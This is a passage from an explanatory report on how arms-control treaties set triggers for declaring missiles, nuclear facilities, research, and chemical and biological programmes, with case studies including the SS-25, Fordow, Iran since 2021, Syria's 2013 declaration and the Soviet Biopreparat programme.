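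A country could still adjust its one new missile during development. It had to notify the other side promptly of the first launch, and again of the 25th launch or the last one before deployment, whichever came earlier. From then on, the design could not vary by more than 5 percent in size or weight. Because this limit began at a specified launch, the negotiators did not have to decide when the missile worked.

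### The dispute over the SS-25

The 5 percent test soon caused a quarrel. The Soviet Union announced in 1984 that the SS-24, a missile launched from railway cars, was its one new type. It was also testing a mobile missile that Americans called the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the older SS-13.

In January 1984 a report to Congress listed a second new missile among seven concerns about Soviet compliance, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1984). A year later Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had violated the limit of one new missile type. Moscow replied in June 1985 that no second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

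Gertz (1986), an American journalist summarising a later US report, wrote that the SS-25 carried 50 percent more warhead weight than the SS-13, and that more than 20 flight tests had shown it to be a completely different missile. This is a second-hand account of one side's case, but if the figure was even roughly right, measurement error could not easily have made a 5 percent difference look that large. In his 1985 message, Reagan called Soviet breaches of the yield limit "likely", but said without qualification that the Soviet Union had violated the rule on new missiles.

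SALT II did not list the weights of existing missiles, so the United States had to estimate the weights of both the old missile and the new one from its own intelligence. It also accused the Soviet Union of unlawfully encrypting telemetry that would have helped with these estimates. Neither country ratified SALT II, though both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

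### What START I required when a new missile appeared

START I dealt with much of this uncertainty by requiring each side to declare its own figures. The State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required notices from before a missile's first flight until its deployment, and sometimes afterwards.

| Event | When notice was due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Size, launch weight and calculated maximum throw-weight |
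| Eighth flight test of a new type | At least 7 days before | Greatest throw-weight shown so far, and calculated maximum at several ranges |
| 20th flight test, unless an earlier event has already made the missile a declared new type | Within 5 days after | Full technical data, with the place and date of an exhibition |
| New variant of an existing missile | Within 5 days after the change | Details of the change, with the place and date of an exhibition |
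| Flight test with more throw-weight than the declared figure | Within 5 days after | New figure and date of the test |
| First flight test of a new kind of strategic weapon | Within 30 days after | Description and date of the test |

A country could not postpone declaring a new type by stopping at 19 flights. It also had to give notice if it declared that the missile counted under the treaty's warhead and throw-weight rules, and at least 30 days before deploying the missile. The earliest of these dates applied.

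Suppose a country had flown a prototype 12 times and planned to deploy it on 1 September. It would have had to give notice by 2 August and exhibit the missile 15 to 30 days after the notice. The other side would therefore have seen the missile by the day of its deployment, rather than up to a year afterwards, as under the Vienna Document.

The notice that a prototype was leaving the factory contained only a calculation of how much the missile should be able to carry, because it had not yet flown. Inspectors could later compare a real missile with the declared measurements at an exhibition. Because the two sides declared a forecast early and checked the missile later, they didn't have to argue about when it had become capable.

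START I also covered missiles that could carry more warheads than their owners chose to test. A new type normally counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. But the treaty text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor sets a minimum for some new types, including those with a single warhead. To calculate it, inspectors took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divided that by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, and rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 120 kilograms counted as carrying at least three warheads, even if every test flight had carried one. This discouraged building an oversized missile, testing it with a single warhead and adding more later.

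### New START and its end

New START, in force from 2011, kept notices and exhibitions for new types and variants of missile. In November 2019, for example, Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a gliding warhead launched on an older long-range missile, about a month before the warhead entered service. If one side suspected that the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in a joint commission.

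Russia stopped sending these notices when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the legal duty to send them ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither Russia nor the United States now has to announce a new missile type, exhibit it or let inspectors check its dimensions. The launch notices that continue under the 1988 agreement do not replace these requirements.

### What a country could develop without giving notice

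Most of these rules are activity triggers, and negotiators chose activities that usually indicate a capability. A missile is likely to work by its 20th flight, but the duty to declare it would have arisen even if all 20 flights had failed. SALT II's rule on MIRVs was closer to an achievement trigger, because a flight with several independently targetable warheads changed the status of every missile of that type.

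START I's throw-weight notice had a true achievement trigger. If a missile carried more on a test flight than its declared throw-weight, the country had five days to report the new value. This could work because throw-weight is a single number on an agreed scale, and both sides received data from the flight. A country could still avoid the notice by testing the missile with a lighter load than it could carry, but its own generals would then have to trust that the missile could carry a heavier load without a test flight to confirm it.

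The rules were effective largely because of this need for tests, which varied by technology. The yield limit took effect almost two years after the treaty was signed, and American designers used the time to test warheads at two to seven times the coming limit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told Congress in 1987 that these tests had provided enough data to certify the yields of several later weapons, including the warhead for the Trident II missile. Designers also became better at predicting a large warhead's yield from a smaller test. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that the test treaties had not prevented either side from developing new types of warhead.

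The rules also largely failed to cover accuracy. A better guidance system can make a missile far more dangerous to an enemy's silos without changing its length, propellant or throw-weight. SALT II would not have treated the improved missile as a new type, and START I did not list greater accuracy alone as a trigger for notice. Van der Vink and Paine note that better accuracy also reduced the military value of very large warheads, so the yield limit became less important as missiles improved.

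Design and laboratory work did not trigger a duty to notify. A country could design a missile, test its components and build much of the first prototype before it owed the 48-hour notice. A new kind of weapon could remain undeclared for longer, until 30 days after its first flight, whether or not that flight succeeded. If START I had still been in force when Russia began flying Burevestnik, its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Russia would probably have owed the United States a description within 30 days of the first test, even if the missile crashed.

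## Nuclear facilities, materials and research

Washington and Moscow exchanged notices about weapons that each openly possessed. Nearly every other country has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 never to acquire nuclear weapons. These countries report on their civilian nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some researchers would like to copy for AI.

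Other governments mostly want to know whether a country is getting close to having a nuclear bomb, but the country only has to report how much uranium and plutonium it holds, which nuclear plants it is building and, in many cases, what research it supports.

### What a safeguards agreement requires

Each country signs a safeguards agreement based on a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The agreement is meant to let inspectors promptly detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, from peaceful use. The country keeps its own accounts of the material, and the inspectors check them.

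| Event | When the report is due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement takes effect | Within 30 days of the end of that month | All nuclear material under safeguards |
| The country plans a new facility | As early as possible before nuclear material arrives | Purpose, location, capacity, layout and accounting methods |
| Stocks of material change | Within 30 days of the end of the month | Each batch, with the date of the change |
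| The operator counts the stock | Within 30 days of the count | Opening and closing stock, and any discrepancy |
| Material may be missing, or has become easier to steal | Without delay | A special report |

The first report is a possession declaration, the last has an incident trigger, and the others mostly have activity triggers. To find a discrepancy, the operator compares the books with the physical count:

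material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing count

Some discrepancy between the material entering a plant and the material leaving it is normal, because scales are imperfect and material sticks in pipes. Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Between November 2008 and October 2009, 10,412 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas went into the plant, and 9,894 kilograms came out as enriched product and waste. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the IAEA attributed the difference of 518 kilograms mainly to gas held up in the plant's cold traps, and found this compatible with the design information Iran had provided. Without that information, inspectors would have had more trouble telling whether the missing gas was trapped or stolen.

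### When uranium becomes pure enough to count

These rules do not cover uranium in a mine or an ore-processing plant. Full safeguards begin when material pure enough to be made into reactor fuel or enriched leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a country imports such material. Before then, the country generally has to report only its imports and any exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

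Purity is a property of the material, so this rule resembles an achievement trigger. Chemists have to succeed in purifying the uranium before full reporting begins. But purity is much easier to establish than whether a weapon works, because a laboratory can measure it. The rule also includes an event with a clear date. If a refinery ships its first pure batch on 10 March, the country must report the change by 30 April. People can still disagree about how pure uranium must be to be "suitable" for fuel or enrichment.

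The threshold is reached long before the material could be used in a bomb. Natural uranium of this purity cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so the country would still have to enrich it or make plutonium from it in a reactor.

The agreement uses a more elaborate measure to exempt small quantities. A country may ask to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment. Below 20 percent, it counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A kilogram at 60 percent therefore counts as 0.6 kilograms, and a kilogram at 5 percent counts as 0.0125. The first contains 12 times as much uranium-235 as the second but uses up 48 times as much of the allowance. This proxy threshold gives more weight to more dangerous material without requiring anyone to decide when its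 owner could build a weapon.

### Notice of the uranium or notice of the decision

INFCIRC/153 leaves the deadline for submitting design information to a separate document, the subsidiary arrangements. The standard rule in that document, Code 3.1, originally required the information at least 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. A country could therefore lawfully build almost an entire enrichment plant before declaring it.

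After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, even though it was a party to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had been checking declared material in other buildings, and their routine access was limited to agreed points.

In 1992 the IAEA's board changed Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), a country must now provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. More detail follows as the design develops.

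The modified rule can give years of extra warning, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when the duty to notify began. Inspectors can watch uranium arrive at a plant, whereas the decision to build one may be made in a conversation or by signing a confidential document.

### Fordow

Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003. On 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was returning to the 180-day version. The IAEA replied the next day, and has maintained since then that a country cannot change its subsidiary arrangements alone.

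On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, which turned out to be at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors visited in October and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Iran had not yet installed any.

Iran said it had begun the plant in the second half of 2007 and planned to start operating it in 2011. If the first uranium had arrived on 1 January 2011, the old rule would have required notice by 5 July 2010, and Iran's letter would have been more than nine months early. Under the modified rule, the letter was about 21 to 27 months late by Iran's own dates.

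Iran's dates were also in dispute. Satellite pictures showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had started in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified rule. Iran replied that the site was one of several emergency centres it had prepared in case of military attack, and that its atomic energy organisation received it only in 2007. The pictures could not settle this because a tunnel dug as a general shelter may look the same from above as one dug for centrifuges. The IAEA asked to interview the plant's designers and see the original drawings.

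It could conclude that Iran had broken the modified rule without establishing the true date, because the notice was late even by Iran's account. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, made the same argument and added that the breach was obvious if construction had started before March 2007, as the United States claimed.

It is less clear how serious the breach was. Six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's legal adviser found Iran's refusal to apply the modified rule at other sites inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements, but thought it difficult to call a return to the old timing a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The IAEA had accepted that timing for about 22 years as satisfying the agreement's vague phrase "as early as possible".

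### Which research a country must declare

Even the modified rule does not apply until a country decides to build a facility. Iraq had also shown how much a country could do without nuclear material, including developing enrichment machines and making their parts. INFCIRC/153 largely did not cover such work.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved another standard agreement, the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to join. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

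The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) makes research and development declarable even if it uses no nuclear material. The work must relate specifically to developing a process or system for one of these purposes:

- converting nuclear material from one chemical form to another
- enriching uranium
- making nuclear fuel
- reactors, including critical facilities, which are typically low-power reactors for experiments
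- reprocessing used fuel, which separates out plutonium and uranium
- processing certain waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

The definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as work on medical and agricultural uses, industrial radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, and better maintenance.

How much a country must declare also depends on its role in the research. It must give a general description and the location of all such work, at home or abroad, that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf. For other research within its territory, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only for enrichment, reprocessing and the waste category.

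Suppose a state university uses government money to build a test stand for an empty centrifuge rotor. The government must declare the project even if it never involves uranium. If a private company does the same work without government involvement, the government must make a reasonable effort to find out about it and report it. Neither declaration needs to include a physicist's work on the general theory of rotating gases. Cases are harder to classify when a theoretical model gradually turns into a design for a machine.

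The protocol also requires a country to report some manufacturing, such as where firms make centrifuge rotor tubes and on what scale. Whether an item is on the list sometimes depends on a measurable property, much as full safeguards depend on the material's purity. Graphite counts as "nuclear grade" if it has less than five parts per million of boron equivalent and a density above 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

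Each country updates most of this information once a year, by 15 May, for the previous calendar year, so the IAEA might not learn until May 2028 about a project that started in January 2027. The country must also send its general plans for the next ten years, including planned research, once the responsible authorities approve them. These plans can give much earlier warning, although a government is unlikely to submit one for a secret programme.

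The IAEA does not routinely verify each of these declarations. It can visit selected locations, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, to resolve doubts or check for undeclared work. It can also ask to take environmental samples, such as dust, soil or water, at places the country has not declared.

The declaration covers the subject and location of the research. If a laboratory doubles the output of its centrifuge, its country can produce bomb material more easily, but the government can keep describing the project in the same general terms.

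### No duty to announce a bomb

Suppose a country's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grows from 40 to 44 kilograms in May. About 42 kilograms of this uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. This is the amount from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The country has to report the four-kilogram increase by 30 June, on the same terms as any other increase, but it doesn't have to report that its stock now exceeds a significant quantity.

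The IAEA and other governments work out what the figures imply. Given the danger, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Besides the material, a country needs a working weapon design, explosives that compress or assemble the material, and people who can put it all together. None of these is on the Additional Protocol's list of research. Because the NPT forbids these countries to make nuclear weapons, declaring weapon design work would in most cases mean admitting a violation.

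The agreement allows a country to remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The country must identify the activity, promise not to use the material in weapons and keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity. It does not have to reveal classified information about the activity.

The NPT uses an achievement test to divide its members into two groups. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this test, and the treaty exempts them from the safeguards that all other members must accept.

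By requiring an explosion, the negotiators avoided judging who knew how to build a bomb. An explosion has a date, and other countries can usually detect it. No country could qualify after the cut-off date, so India, which exploded a device in 1974, could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

South Africa's case shows that the definition reveals little about what a country can do. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its safeguards agreement took effect that September, so it had to give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material by 30 October. The list had to include the enriched uranium from the bombs, but South Africa did not have to disclose that the uranium had been in bombs. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993, about 17 months after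 the list was due. His disclosure was voluntary and helped inspectors understand the uranium they were already checking.

North Korea made its announcement for the opposite purpose. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the NPT, and in February 2005 its foreign ministry said it had made nuclear weapons for self-defence. Outsiders had no good way to check this claim. North Korea first tested a device in October 2006, and most estimates put the explosion at less than a kiloton, which suggested the design had not worked as intended.

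South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons program after giving up its bombs, because it wanted other countries to trust it. North Korea disclosed its weapons to deter attack. A country still building its first weapon has neither reason to disclose its program, and may expect to be attacked if it does.

The NPT's rule on withdrawal is the nearest thing to a required warning. A country that wants to leave must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. This is an activity trigger, and it applies whether or not the country can build a bomb. North Korea tried to give only one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the period after giving notice in 1993 and before suspending that withdrawal.

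### Iran since its reporting stopped

Iran resumed the modified Code 3.1 and applied the Additional Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, but stopped both in February 2021. Inspectors kept visiting its declared enrichment plants but lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) therefore gives no current figure for Iran's centrifuges, but it estimates the country's uranium stocks on 13 June 2025 to a tenth of a kilogram, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though it did not mean that Iran had one.

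Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors left, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran agreed in September to resume inspections but terminated the agreement in November.

Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear facilities ended at different times. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by late February inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction. Iran gave them no access to the damaged sites and no report on what had happened to the material there. Inspections stopped again after new American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September, but the European Union complained in its *EU Statement on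 Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that they could not carry out inspections in the reporting period between those visits.

The bombing itself should have prompted Iran to make a declaration. The IAEA has told Iran that it must report on the damaged facilities "without delay", citing the article on special reports in Iran's safeguards agreement. But a duty triggered by an incident requires the most information when the country may be least willing to give it. A report on where the surviving uranium is would be very useful to anyone planning another strike. The IAEA has to keep such information confidential, but Iran evidently doubts that this is enough. According to the Associated Press, Iran stressed confidentiality in a letter objecting to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

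A declaration without details may be of little use. On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began first. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The location is among the first things design information should include. If Iran had followed the modified Code 3.1, it would have sent preliminary details when it decided to build the plant, and inspectors could have visited long before the war.

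Satellite pictures provide only some of the missing information. In February 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying, and asked for an inspection. Iran replied that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances.

The war makes it hard to say how much of this ignorance comes from Iran's refusal to report. Bombs may have buried or scattered some of the uranium, so even a cooperative government might struggle to account for it. The centrifuges are clearer evidence of the effect of not reporting, because the IAEA had lost track of them more than four years before the first attack.

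In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, the board did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks.

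By then the estimate of 440.9 kilograms was 17 months old. Iranian members of parliament were also debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Withdrawal would also end Iran's safeguards agreement, which remains in force only while Iran belongs to the treaty.

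## Chemical and biological declarations

A country that has promised never to build a nuclear bomb cannot declare one without admitting that it broke its promise. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a country join while it still has chemical weapons, as long as it declares and then destroys them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments instead send one another yearly forms about their laboratories, vaccine plants and outbreaks of disease.

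Both treaties cover materials whose danger depends on how their owner intends to use them. Ink makers use a solvent called thiodiglycol, and a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb. The chemical treaty therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. The biological treaty has a similar test.

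### Declaring a chemical arsenal

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the chemical treaty. The treaty's section on declarations, *Article III*, gives each country 30 days after joining to state whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons. If it does, it must give their location and quantity, a detailed inventory and a general plan for destroying them. It must also list every chemical weapons factory it has had since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site it has used mainly to develop such weapons.

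Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention triggers a possession declaration, which a country must make even if it has no chemical weapons. A rusty shell from 1950 must be declared just like a new one, so nobody has to decide whether the weapons work. A country may leave out weapons that it buried before 1977 and never dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas and other riot control agents, but a member country must name each agent it holds for that purpose and update the list within 30 days of any change. The treaty has no rule for announcing new chemical weapons because members may not acquire them.

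Governments could accept such a revealing declaration because they were about to lose the weapons anyway. Inspectors visit each declared factory between 90 and 120 days after the country joins, check the equipment against the declared inventory and install seals. Within a year of joining, each country had to start destroying any factory that made the most dangerous agents, and it had to finish by 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect. The destruction had to proceed in stages, under a principle called "levelling out" in the treaty text published by the OPCW. Negotiators defined the stages by production capacity, in tonnes of agent, so that no country could keep a large lead while its rivals disarmed.

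The treaty also made it less embarrassing for states to declare their weapons honestly. In 1992 India and Pakistan had promised in a joint declaration never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons. In June 1997 India declared to the OPCW that it had a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. The stockpile contradicted the spirit of the 1992 promise, but the treaty only required India to destroy it.

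Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Libya's 2004 declaration was incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had withheld. OPCW inspectors had visited Libya's declared sites for years without finding them.

### Syria's 2013 declaration

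Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993. In one of the worst attacks, in August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Washington and Moscow instead worked out a plan under which Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty.

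That October, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014. Syria did not declare everything, but its declaration led to the removal of a large arsenal during a civil war.

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Syria soon added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans, and later some research laboratories. Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared no such work. Syria said it had never produced chemical weapons at one plant, but the OPCW concluded that it had produced or weaponised nerve agents there. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven.

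A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria must therefore have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more after the ships left. Either would have broken the treaty, and Syria had not declared the means to do it.

Syria's President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, compared with the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Some of these suspected sites may turn out to be empty, but if even a fraction were involved, the omissions from the declaration would go well beyond a few clerical mistakes.

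Inspecting the declared sites could confirm what Syria had listed but not prove that the list was complete. The declaration also gave inspectors figures to compare. Suppose a country says it bought 100 tonnes of a sarin ingredient, turned 60 tonnes into sarin and has 25 tonnes left. Inspectors can ask about the other 15 tonnes without knowing where to look for them. A government that refuses to declare anything never has to explain such a discrepancy.

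Syria had no duty to declare chlorine that it kept for treating drinking water. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped cylinders of chlorine on several towns, including Douma in April 2018. A cylinder became a chemical weapon once someone intended to drop it on people, and no inventory could record that change in intent.

### What chemical factories report

The treaty has a separate system for lawful industry. It sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry uses them. The thresholds below come from FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the part of the treaty with the detailed rules.

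| Chemicals | Examples | Yearly amount above which a declaration is due | Yearly amount above which routine inspections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, nitrogen mustards | 100 grams for research, medicine or drugs; any amount for protection against chemical weapons | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent), amiton, thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram of BZ, 100 kilograms of amiton or another listed toxic chemical, 1 tonne of a listed ingredient | Ten times the declaration amount |
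| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals made by synthesis | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. For Schedule 2, the US rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* cover processing and consuming a chemical as well as producing it. This matters because a factory that buys and uses thiodiglycol may be making ink or mustard gas.

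The thresholds are proxies that balance the danger of a chemical against the burden on industry, and amounts below them can still be dangerous. Far less than 30 tonnes of phosgene could kill a great many people, but plastics makers use so much of it that a threshold of a few kilograms would have required every small user to file a declaration.

Each year, countries declare past activities by the end of March. They declare the next year's planned Schedule 1 work at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before. For a new Schedule 1 facility, a country must send the location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before operations begin, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

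A state can promise notice of something that only a private company knows about if it requires the company to report first. Suppose an American drug company wants to make a few kilograms a year of a nitrogen mustard that doctors use to treat some cancers, starting on 1 July 2027. CustomsMobile's *New Schedule 1 production facility*, a copy of the US regulation, requires companies to tell the government 200 days before production starts. The company must report by 13 December 2026, and the government then has until 2 January 2027 to notify the OPCW.

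These are activity triggers. A factory that could make 500 tonnes of phosgene a year, but makes none and plans to make none, has nothing to declare under Schedule 3. Some declarations do include capability. A country must state how much of each declared Schedule 2 chemical a plant could produce in a year. The treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, allows this capacity to be measured in test runs or calculated from the plant's design. Neither figure shows whether anyone plans to use the capacity for weapons.

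A system based on lists can also fail to keep up with new chemicals. Soviet scientists developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. Members added them to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. The change took effect on 7 June 2020. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but until then governments did not have to make Schedule 1 declarations for laboratories producing small amounts for research. If such a laboratory planned to continue its work in 2021, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020.

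### The biological forms

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no organisation like the OPCW. Its Implementation Support Unit has a staff of four, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). In 1986 members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and they expanded the exchange in 1991. The forms for this exchange are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to the unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

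| Subject | What a government reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres | Name, location and general work of laboratories with the strictest safety measures | Most work in ordinary laboratories |
| Biodefence programmes | Aims, funding, sites and staff | Detailed plans and unpublished results |
| Outbreaks | Diseases that depart from the normal pattern, with the area and number of cases if known | Independent evidence of the cause |
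| Vaccine plants | Plants making vaccines for humans, and the diseases these prevent | How much each plant can produce; vaccines for animals |
| Past programmes | Offensive and defensive work since 1946 | Records that would support the account |

Two shorter forms cover national laws and the publication of research. An incident triggers the outbreak form, although governments usually fill it in months later. They use the other forms mostly to describe continuing activities, much as they describe their nuclear research to the IAEA.

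Participation is rising from a low base. In 2021, for the first time, half the members submitted forms. A record 113 members, about 60 percent, submitted them in 2024, and 108 had done so by 12 September 2025. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of talks in Geneva, the head of the support unit says that the number of members that had never submitted a form fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The unit head adds that only 67 members met the April 2025 deadline and that about 65 percent of the submissions were open only to other governments.

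The support unit surveyed about 60 of the people responsible for preparing their country's forms. Only 7 percent said they regularly looked at reports from other countries, and 29 percent said they never did. The unit has no mandate to analyse the contents, so nobody is responsible for checking whether a government's report contradicts the one it submitted the year before.

### Biopreparat and the 1992 admission

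The Soviet Union helped found the biological weapons treaty, and began a huge secret expansion of its own weapons programme at about the time it signed. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for producing vaccines and other medicines. Some of its institutes did make medicines, but behind this cover tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had the equipment to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

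In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and were still telling foreign scientists this in 1988. The outbreak form would not have exposed the lie, because the government that reports an outbreak also states its cause.

The Soviet Union took part in the yearly exchange when it began in 1987. Its early reports listed laboratories that handled dangerous microbes, including Biopreparat institutes, and described their work as peaceful or defensive. The laboratories existed at the declared locations and studied the declared diseases, so Moscow had to lie only about the purpose of the work.

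Instead, the weapons programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it to British intelligence. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment and test chambers that were hard to explain as vaccine research, but their hosts denied any offensive purpose.

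After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to report that offensive work had continued until March of that year. American and British officials thought the report badly understated what the programme had produced. In the Geneva talks, Russia cited the forms it had submitted every year since 1987 as evidence of its commitment, but by its own admission it had been running an illegal weapons programme during the first five of those years.

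The United States has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The declaration forms cannot settle this dispute, just as they could not have settled the one over Biopreparat.

### Telling a vaccine from a weapon

The United States has also left work that would have looked suspicious out of its yearly forms. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. The government had reported neither project. Officials called both defensive, saying they were meant to find out what terrorists or other countries could do.

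A Soviet official could have given the same justification for a similar bomblet. Outsiders need evidence about orders, plans and quantities to judge such work, and a list of laboratories contains little of that evidence.

Quantities can sometimes reveal a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations imposed inspections on Iraq that went far beyond the biological treaty. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made animal feed. But inspectors found that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In 1995 it admitted it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons, with Al Hakam as its main plant.

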